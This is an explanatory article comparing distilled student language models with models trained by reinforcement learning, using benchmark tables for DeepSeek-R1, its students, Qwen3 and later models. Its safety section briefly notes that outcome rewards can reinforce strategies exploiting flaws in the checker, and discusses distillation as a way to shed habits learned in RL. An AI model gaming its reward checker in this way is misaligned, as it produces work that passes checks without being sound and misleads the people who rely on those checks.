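# The capability gap between distilled student models and models trained by reinforcement learning

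## Distillation, reinforcement learning and what the gap means

A language model can learn step-by-step reasoning in two main ways. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes out worked solutions, and developers train another model (the student) to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems itself, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Either method can start from a base model, which has been pretrained to continue text but not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The capability gap is the difference in test scores between models trained in these two ways.

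The best-known case dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, and six smaller students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with RL. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the students received no RL and learned only by imitating 800,000 samples generated with R1.

### Copying a teacher's answers

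Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this next-token prediction to a fixed set of example answers. When the examples are a teacher's reasoning traces (its written working, up to and including the final answer), SFT is a form of distillation, called offline distillation because the teacher wrote its answers in advance. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's trace of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises the loss

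$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. If the student already gave the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Most of the pressure thus falls on the places where the student would have written something else. Nothing in the formula refers to correctness, so a flawed trace counts as much as a sound one unless the developers filter it out beforehand.

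Training a student on a teacher's text predates reasoning models. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation (2016)* described the method for machine translation. A trained teacher is run over the training set, and the student is trained on its output with the ordinary next-token loss. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, show how this loss follows from the more demanding goal of matching the teacher's whole probability distribution at every position. The difference between the two distributions is usually measured by the KL divergence. Computing it exactly requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, but one can estimate it from the single token the teacher wrote, as the teacher's log probability for that token minus the student's. The teacher's term does not depend on the student's parameters $\theta$, so dropping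 it leaves the next-token loss used in SFT. A developer can therefore distil from a model even if they can see only its text.

When a student model trains on finished text from a teacher, it always continues the teacher's writing, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation is designed to address this mismatch. The student writes the answer, and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it at each token.

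### Rewarding a model's own answers

RL with verifiable rewards needs no worked solutions, only problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics the program compares the final answer with a known one; for code it runs the submission against test cases. DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many later studies also use. For each problem the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the checker gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting.) GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

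$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight had been wrong, or all eight right, every reward would have equalled the mean, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing about solving that problem.

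GRPO keeps updates small by clipping the ratio between the model's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to move far in one step, and by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Training still requires many answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by RL with no SFT beforehand, generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

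Apart from GRPO's clipping and KL penalty, the two methods are similar. SFT raises the log probability of the teacher's tokens, all with a weight of one, while GRPO raises or lowers the log probability of the model's own tokens, weighted by the advantage. A student can therefore learn from the solution to a problem it would never have solved by itself, whereas under RL the same problem yields no signal until some attempt succeeds. Because every token in an answer shares one advantage, RL also reinforces mistakes inside a correct solution, and it takes many samples to separate them from the useful steps. However, RL can improve a model without anyone having written a better answer first.

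### The tests and their noise

Most of the evidence on the gap comes from four tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high-school students in the United States. It has two papers of 15 problems each year, and every answer is a whole number. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty, many of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond consists of doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. LiveCodeBench continually collects new programming problems from three contest sites, so developers can test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends.

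The usual score is pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. Because a model samples its tokens at random, one attempt gives only a rough estimate of pass@1, so careful evaluators average over several. DeepSeek averaged over 64 attempts per question on AIME and GPQA Diamond, 16 on MATH-500 and 8 on LiveCodeBench.

How far chance can move a score depends mainly on the number of problems. For a model with a true success rate $p$ on a test of $n$ problems, the standard error of one run is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a rate of 70% this gives:

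| Test | Problems | Value of one problem (points) | Standard error of one run at 70% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | varies with the dates chosen | – | – |

The 8.4 points for AIME include random variation from both the model's sampling and the choice of 30 problems. Repeated attempts reduce only the sampling variation. *Stepwise Think-Critique (2025)* reports sixteen separate evaluations of one model on AIME 2024, each averaging eight attempts per problem, with a mean score of 27.7 and a standard deviation of 2.0. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models (2026)* reports scores of 71.7, 67.9 and 70.8 from three such evaluations of another model. Even with eight attempts per problem, a difference of two or three points on AIME may therefore be only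 sampling variation.

Scores from single runs are much less reliable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models twenty times each and reported a spread of 5 to 15 points between runs, with AIME among the worst cases. They advise at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME. They also found that running the same model on different hardware could change its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

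Training also adds noise, which repeated testing cannot remove. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language (2026)* repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed, and the scores varied about twice as much as the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark would suggest. Most published comparisons rest on one training run per method. Many of the students and RL models in this literature also start from Alibaba's Qwen models, and *One Symptom, Three Levers (2026)* warns that even a random training signal can raise those models' scores. A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that a method taught the model anything.

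### Three comparisons under one name

Writers often conflate three different measurements of the "gap". The first compares the student with its teacher. The second compares the student with a model of the same size trained by direct RL (RL applied to a base model with no distillation first, also called zero-RL). The third compares the student before and after a round of RL. Each gap can be positive or negative.

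A student usually scores lower than its teacher. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8 and its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6, a gap of 7.2 points. The student is also about a twentieth of R1's size, so the gap should not all be attributed to distillation. A student that is larger than its teacher can even outscore it. Liu and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train an 8-billion-parameter student by on-policy distillation, and in one variant, which applied the teacher's correction to a single token per answer, the student scored higher than the teacher on AIME 2025.

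Set beside a same-size model trained by direct RL, the student of R1 looks very different. DeepSeek took the base model from which it had made the 32-billion-parameter student, gave it more than 10,000 steps of RL instead, and got 47.0 on AIME 2024. The student was ahead by 25.6 points, far more than noise could produce with 64 attempts per problem. Other pairs are less one-sided. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested 7-billion-parameter models under uniform conditions, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a direct-RL model, scored 83.9 on MATH-500 against 80.8 for s1.1, a student trained on R1's traces. On AIME 2025 the order reversed, 15.7 to 21.0. (The match is not perfect, since s1.1 started from the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model.)

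The effect of RL on an existing student varies just as much. In the same retest, R1's smallest student scored 28.7 on AIME 2024, and DeepScaleR, which is that student after further RL, scored 37.0. The difference is about three times its standard error, given the spread across ten runs of each. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026), RL lowered one 0.6-billion-parameter student's score on MATH-500 from about 45% to 36%, but raised the score of another student of the same size, distilled with a different loss, from about 40% to 45%.

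The same distilled student can trail its teacher, beat a model of its own size trained directly with RL, and still improve with RL. None of these results can be inferred from another, or established simply by comparing released models. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that two released models may differ at once in their training signal, their style of reasoning and the computing power behind them. Even DeepSeek's pair of 32-billion-parameter models, which share a base model, differ in the computing power behind them, because the student benefits from all the RL that went into R1.

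### Why the size of the gap matters for safety

Outcome rewards reinforce whatever passes the check, including strategies that exploit a flaw in the checker. This has led some AI safety researchers to consider training models by imitation alone, on the theory that an imitator has less reason to do things its demonstrator would never do. The usual objection is that imitation limits capability. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling (2018)* judged imitation of humans unlikely to stay competitive, since even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. *Conditioning Predictive Models (2023)* credits imitation with many safety benefits but sees the same ceiling. The gap between distilled and RL-trained models is part of this loss. Copying a stronger AI instead of a human raises the ceiling, but that teacher was itself trained by RL, so outcome rewards still shape the student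 indirectly. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers whether distillation could still make the student safer than its teacher. Developers could take a model that learned bad habits during RL, select or filter its outputs, and train the original base model on what is left, hoping to keep the skills without the habits. This could fail if subtly bad outputs slip through the filter, or if clean outputs still carry enough information about the teacher for the student to end up with a similar internal structure. Redwood has in mind a student of roughly the teacher's size, and expects it to recover most or all of the teacher's performance. The 7.2-point gap between R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student is therefore a poor estimate of how much capability this proposal would lose, because it includes the effect of shrinking the model.

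## How far released students score below their teachers

The 7.2-point gap between R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student was measured on one test. DeepSeek released six students in all, and Alibaba's Qwen team later published scores for five of them on more than twenty benchmarks. In those results, the students score from about 3 to almost 90 points below R1.

### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek originally built the students' training set for R1 itself. R1 went through a short round of SFT, a round of RL, a second and much larger round of SFT, and a final round of RL. The 800,000 samples were made for the second SFT round. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the developers sampled several answers to each reasoning problem from the model after its first RL round and kept only the correct ones. They also threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 samples.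 Another 200,000, covering writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, came largely from the data and methods behind DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, for two to three passes over the whole set. It left out RL to demonstrate distillation on its own, though it expected that adding RL could raise the scores substantially.

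| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671B) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
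| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |

(B stands for billions of parameters. Codeforces is a programming-contest site that rates its contestants much as chess federations do.)

Among the Qwen students, the AIME gap shrinks from 50.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 24.3 at 7 billion, 10.1 at 14 billion and 7.2 at 32 billion. Factors other than size also affect scores. The 70-billion Llama student has more than twice the parameters of the largest Qwen student but scores 2.6 points lower on AIME, though 3.1 higher on GPQA Diamond. The two smallest Qwen students started from models that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, which may be why the 7-billion student scores 5.1 points higher than the 8-billion Llama student on AIME but 2.0 lower on LiveCodeBench.

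MATH-500 makes every student look close to R1 because R1 has almost no room left to improve. R1 gets 2.7% of the problems wrong, the 32-billion-parameter student 5.7% and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 16.1%, so the 32-billion-parameter student is only 3 points behind R1 but makes about twice as many errors. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest student's score of 33.8% is not far above the roughly 25% that guessing would earn, since each question offers four choices.

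Some of the gap on AIME comes from the student's inconsistency. DeepSeek also scored each model on the most common of its 64 answers to each problem. By that measure the 7-billion-parameter student scores 83.3 and R1 86.7, so the gap falls from 24.3 points to 3.4, or about one problem. On most of the problems the student often gets wrong, the right answer is still its most common one.

The training history also complicates the choice of teacher, because the students copied reasoning traces written by the checkpoint from the end of the first RL round, not by the final R1. That checkpoint, which DeepSeek calls R1-Dev2, scored 74.0 on AIME 2024 and 1687 on Codeforces. The 32-billion-parameter student is practically level with it on both, at 72.6 and 1691, but falls further behind on GPQA Diamond (62.1 against 70.7) and LiveCodeBench (57.2 against 63.5).

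### The same student on other tests

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team lists R1 and its 32-billion student on the same 23 benchmarks. Nine of them show how much the gap varies:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | 32B student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 97.3 | 94.3 | 3.0 |
| BFCL v3 | calling software tools | 56.9 | 53.5 | 3.4 |
| AIME 2024 | harder competition mathematics | 79.8 | 72.6 | 7.2 |
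| GPQA Diamond | doctorate-level science | 71.5 | 62.1 | 9.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | recent programming problems | 64.3 | 54.5 | 9.8 |
| AIME 2025 | the following year's AIME | 70.0 | 49.6 | 20.4 |
| MT-AIME2024 | AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 73.5 | 44.6 | 28.9 |
| Arena-Hard | open-ended requests, graded by another model | 92.3 | 60.8 | 31.5 |
| Multi-IF | instructions over several turns, in 8 languages | 67.7 | 31.3 | 36.4 |

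Most of the R1 figures match DeepSeek's own. AIME 2025 is an exception. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 11.3 correct answers out of 15, or 75%, apparently on one of that year's two exams.

Apart from tool calling, the tests at the top of the table are the ones most similar to DeepSeek's training set. At least four things could explain why the student falls so much further behind on the others, and the published scores give some evidence on each.

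**Familiarity with the test.** The AIME 2024 problems had been online for most of a year when DeepSeek released the students. DeepSeek took its mathematical fine-tuning problems only from competitions before 2023, and removed text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question. It could not filter the data Alibaba and Meta had used to pretrain the students' starting models. If that data included the 2024 problems, the 7.2-point gap understates the real difference, and the 20.4-point gap is closer to it.

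The 2025 contest does seem harder in general. R1 scores 9.8 points lower on it than on the 2024 contest, and R1 was released before the 2025 contest, so it cannot have been trained on those problems. The 32-billion-parameter student drops 23.0 points, the 14-billion student 25.2 and the 8-billion Llama student 22.6. These larger drops make it reasonable to suspect that the students' training data included the 2024 problems, but the scores cannot confirm it. The 32-billion student's extra loss amounts to only about four problems out of 30, and a weaker model may lose more points when problems get harder.

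The student's training data is narrow. Mathematics and code make up 75% of the 800,000 samples. Their traces are also much longer than the rest, so they account for about 92% of the tokens, based on DeepSeek's average lengths. General material accounts for about 6% and science for about 1%. SFT sums its loss over tokens, so longer traces count for more in training. Most samples contain a single question and answer, which DeepSeek warned might limit R1 in longer conversations. The student's weakest result in the table is on Multi-IF, which tests longer conversations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student, which started from a model that already followed instructions, scored 57.6 on that test, almost twice as high.

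The mathematics samples are also mainly in Chinese and English. On the multilingual AIME, the 32-billion student scores 28.0 points lower when the same problems appear in languages other than English, while R1 scores 6.3 points lower. The larger Llama student drops 40.7 points, from 70.0 to 29.3, so more parameters did not help. R1 trained on the same samples, so the narrow data must have combined with something missing from the students' starting models to cause their larger drops.

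The 32-billion-parameter student starts from a weaker model. It is built on the Qwen2.5 family, which officially supports 29 languages, so at least 26 of the 55 languages in the multilingual test lack official support. With a twentieth of R1's parameters, the student can also store fewer facts, which probably matters most on GPQA Diamond.

R1's last round of RL came after DeepSeek had collected the students' training samples, so the students could not copy anything R1 learned in it. The round included rewards for helpfulness from a separate model trained on 66,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. DeepSeek produced those comparisons by prompting DeepSeek-V3 in the format used by Arena-Hard. R1 therefore had practice, which the students lacked, at something very close to that test.

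DeepSeek's intermediate scores can separate the last two explanations. R1-Dev3 is the 671-billion-parameter base model after SFT on the same 800,000 samples, before the last round of RL, so it is in effect a seventh student, as large as R1. The score gap between the 32-billion-parameter student and R1-Dev3 reflects the starting model, and the gap between R1-Dev3 and R1 reflects the last RL round.

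| Test | 32B student | R1-Dev3 | R1 | Due to starting model | Due to last RL round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 60.8 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
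| Codeforces rating | 1691 | 1746 | 2029 | 55 | 283 |

(The student's IFEval and Arena-Hard scores come from the Qwen team, and the other figures from DeepSeek.)

The starting model accounts for nearly all of the gap on GPQA Diamond and most of it on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. The last RL round accounts for about half of the gap on IFEval and Arena-Hard, and most of it on Codeforces and MATH-500, though the MATH-500 gap is only 3 points. These splits are rough, because DeepSeek trained the two models with slightly different settings and some of the differences are within noise. The split can't be calculated for AIME 2025 or the multilingual AIME, which have two of the widest gaps, because DeepSeek did not publish R1-Dev3's scores on them.

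R1-Dev3 also beat R1-Dev2, the model that generated the reasoning traces it was trained on, by 78.1 to 74.0 on AIME 2024. Because DeepSeek had filtered out the wrong answers, a student of the same size could learn from solutions that were better than its source's average attempt.

### The Qwen3 students

Alibaba's Qwen3 family provides a second set of students, and the gaps there are much more even. The family has two teachers, Qwen3-32B and the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. The Qwen team trained six smaller models first on teacher-written answers and then by on-policy distillation, with no RL stage at the end. The team does not specify which teacher taught which student, so the table allows a comparison with either.

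| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Multilingual AIME | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v5 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (teacher) | 85.7 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 81.4 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 65.7 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3 | 70.4 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 65.6 | 60.7 | 55.9 | 54.2 | 76.6 |
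| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 36.8 | 36.1 | 40.1 | 33.2 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.7 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 27.9 | 12.3 | 8.5 |

Qwen3-8B scores 5.4 to 9.6 points below Qwen3-32B across all six tests, and 9.1 to 15.4 points below the flagship. Its gap does not widen on the newer AIME or on open-ended requests nearly as much as the gap for R1's student does. The gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B is modestly larger on the multilingual version of AIME 2024 (9.6 points) than on the English version (5.4 points).

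Scores fall most steeply among the smallest models. On AIME 2024, they fall by 2.2 points from 8 billion to 4 billion parameters, by 25.5 from 4 billion to 1.7 billion, and by another 37.6 from 1.7 billion to 0.6 billion. Arena-Hard scores start falling earlier, with a drop of 9.2 points between 8 billion and 4 billion. A developer who tested the smallest model only on MATH-500, where it scores 77.6, would see a gap of about 20 points to either teacher and miss the gap of 70 or more on AIME 2024.

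Qwen3-14B is the most useful comparison with DeepSeek's students. R1's 32-billion-parameter student falls progressively further behind R1 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the multilingual AIME and Arena-Hard, while Qwen3-14B is within a point of R1 on all four. Qwen3-14B has less than half as many parameters as that student, and the Qwen team rates its base model as comparable to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek used. Distillation therefore does not always cause large gaps on new problems, other languages and open-ended requests.

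The cause of the difference is harder to identify. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on 119 languages and large amounts of synthetic mathematics, so a Qwen3 base model and another with a similar average score may not be equally prepared for these tests. Alibaba also distilled both long reasoning and short direct answers, and corrected the students on their own outputs. If the teachers were the finished models, as their names suggest, the students could also pick up what the teachers had learned in their last round of RL, unlike the students of R1. Qwen3 also came out after the 2025 AIME, so its developers could not rule out exposure to those problems as easily as DeepSeek could for R1.

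### A stronger teacher in May 2025

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and used the new version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, to train another student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. According to DeepSeek's model card, the company post-trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model on the new teacher's reasoning traces, so the student shares its base with Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B. The table takes the teacher's scores from the card and the two 8-billion-parameter models' scores from the *DeepSeek-R1* usage notes.

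| Test | R1-0528 (teacher) | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Gap | Alibaba's Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 91.4 | 86.0 | 5.4 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.5 | 76.3 | 11.2 | 67.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 79.4 | 61.5 | 17.9 | – |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.3 | 60.5 | 12.8 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.0 | 61.1 | 19.9 | 62.0 |

(HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.)

On AIME 2024, this student scores closer to its teacher than R1's 32-billion-parameter student did to R1, with a quarter of the parameters, and it matches Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter flagship. The gap still grows on newer and harder contests. In science, the update raised the teacher's GPQA Diamond score by 9.5 points over the original R1, but the student scored slightly below Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One plausible reason is that reasoning traces teach a model how to work through a problem more easily than they teach it thousands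 of facts. The composition of the traces might matter too, but *DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models* noted at the time that DeepSeek had disclosed neither the data nor the methods.

Outside measurements of the same models differ from DeepSeek's by enough to change the size of the gap. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, scored the student at 63.7 on AIME 2025, 12.6 points below DeepSeek's figure. The chip maker AMD ran the teacher ten times on AIME 2024 and got 88.0, against DeepSeek's 91.4. Combining DeepSeek's AIME 2025 score for the teacher with Artificial Analysis's score for the student gives a gap of 23.8 points, more than twice the 11.2 that DeepSeek's figures give.

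### Students in 2026

By January 2026, a 4-billion-parameter student had outscored the original R1 in mathematics and code. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the model, DASD-4B-Thinking, in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*. They trained it at Alibaba Cloud on 448,000 samples, starting from an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B and using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the teacher.

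| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASD-4B-Thinking (2026) | 88.5 | 83.3 | 69.3 | 68.4 |
| R1 (January 2025) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 71.5 |
| R1's 32B student (January 2025) | 72.6 | 49.6 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

DASD-4B-Thinking has an eighth of the parameters of R1's 32-billion student and scores 33.7 points higher on AIME 2025, so scores from early 2025 are a poor guide to what a student of a given size can reach now. Some of the improvement may come from the testing conditions, because Yan and colleagues allowed up to 102,400 tokens per answer on AIME, while DeepSeek allowed R1's students 32,768. Their student's starting model also dates from July 2025, when the 2025 AIME problems were already public. The main comparison leaves out the student's teacher, gpt-oss-120b, so it doesn't show how far the student falls below it.

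*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026) compares students and teachers under the same settings. It applies on-policy distillation to one student with three different teachers. Every model attempted each problem of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 (an easier American competition) 256 times. The last column gives the share of the teacher's original lead that the student made up.

| Teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher's score | Remaining gap | Lead recovered |
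|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 41.6 | 56.6 | 60.5 | 3.9 | 80% |
| Skywork | 41.6 | 49.4 | 71.1 | 21.7 | 26% |
| R1-7B | 41.6 | 43.5 | 62.0 | 18.5 | 9% |

(Scores are averages over the three competitions.)

The same student, evaluated on the same tests, finished between 3.9 and 21.7 points below its teacher, depending on which teacher it learned from. The lowest-scoring teacher produced the best student. The teachers JustRL and R1-7B score only 1.5 points apart, yet the student closed most of its original gap to one and almost none of its gap to the other.

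### Why published gaps are hard to attribute

Released pairs rarely allow a comparison this clean, because developers change several things at once. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B have the same base model but differ in their teachers, training data and method. DeepSeek trained its student on the teacher's traces, while Alibaba finished with on-policy distillation. Any of these differences could explain the 10-point gap between the two models on AIME 2024.

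The choice of training data alone can have a large effect on a student's score. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter student on several sets of 50,000 mathematical answers, all from gpt-oss-120b. They varied how they selected the answers and the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. With random selection at a low temperature, the student scored 71.9 on AIME 2025. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied and increased the score to 76.1. Favouring answers with many sentences to which the teacher assigned a high probability and the student a low one increased it to 79.2. Doubling the randomly selected high-temperature set to 100,000 answers gave 78.9, slightly below the best score with 50,000.

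The first and the best of these 50,000-answer runs used the same teacher and student, but their scores differ by 7.3 points, as much as R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student differ on AIME 2024. A developer who sees such a gap in a table of released models cannot tell whether the student was too small to learn more or whether a different selection of the teacher's answers would have closed it.

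## Distillation and direct reinforcement learning from the same base model

Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by starting both methods from the same model. They train one copy on a teacher's answers and another by RL, then give both the same tests. The few teams that have done this disagree about which method works better.

### DeepSeek's experiments

The best-known comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of R1's 32-billion-parameter student. DeepSeek gave it more than 10,000 steps of RL on problems in mathematics, code and science, generating over 5 million answers. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for the resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero:

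| Test | Direct RL | R1's 32B student | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 | 23.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |

Taking each model's most common answer hardly narrows the gap on AIME. The RL model's most common answer is wrong on seven more problems than the student's, so its problem is not mainly inconsistency. The RL run was still a partial success, because it brought the base model about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba that scored 50.0 on AIME 2024.

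DeepSeek had less success with its first attempts at direct RL, which used a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer, but the extra text was often repetition. DeepSeek saw gains only when it moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and it advises others who want to test RL from scratch to use large models.

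Another of its experiments suggests that size is not the whole explanation. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B with about 10,000 RL updates. Alibaba had released that model before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its pretraining data should contain no traces from reasoning models. The resulting model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, scored 22.3 on AIME 2024 and 18.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore gain a good deal from direct RL, at least if its developers have already specialised it in mathematics. R1's 7-billion-parameter student scored much higher, 55.5 on AIME 2024, but it started from the newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

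DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a small one works very well, while a small model trained by large-scale RL needs enormous computing power and may still not perform as well. It also concluded that, although distillation is economical, going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

### Beating direct RL with 920 examples

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a distilled student on only 920 samples, compared with 800,000 for DeepSeek's student. They collected every AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, used R1 to generate one solution to each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the solutions for five passes. They did not filter the solutions, so about 15% had wrong final answers. For comparison, they tested three direct-RL models that other teams had trained from the same base model.

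| | Student | DAPO-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 920 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 8,000 | – |
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 34.6 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 34.9 |
| MATH-500 | 93.8 | 68.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 70.1 |
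| Tokens per AIME 2024 answer | 13,975 | 7,916 | 10,174 | 1,182 | 1,148 |

The student leads the best RL model by 10.6 points on AIME 2024 and 16.7 on AIME 2025, but by only 2.3 on GPQA Diamond. DAPO-32B's low score on MATH-500 is probably because every answer in its training set is an integer. In one case the model worked out a fraction and then gave an integer as its final answer.

This comparison is less controlled than DeepSeek's. Hu and colleagues did not train the RL models, and the teams that did chose different problems, answer lengths and stopping points. Old AIME papers are also unusually good practice for a new AIME, although Open-Reasoner-Zero's training set includes some of them too.

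Hu and colleagues attribute the student's lead to what they call flexible reasoning. The RL models mostly set out a plan and follow it step by step, as the base model does. The student's answers look like R1's, with frequent changes of approach and words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to count how often the models tried a different approach and how often they checked their reasoning for errors. On AIME 2024, the student averaged almost eight instances of each per answer, far more than any of the RL models.

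To test whether the words themselves mattered, the researchers stopped the student from generating the most distinctive ones. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2 to 50.3, about the same as DAPO-32B's, while its MATH-500 score fell by only 2.1 points. The student sometimes got around the ban by expressing the same doubts in Chinese, which suggests it had learned a way of working through problems as well as a vocabulary.

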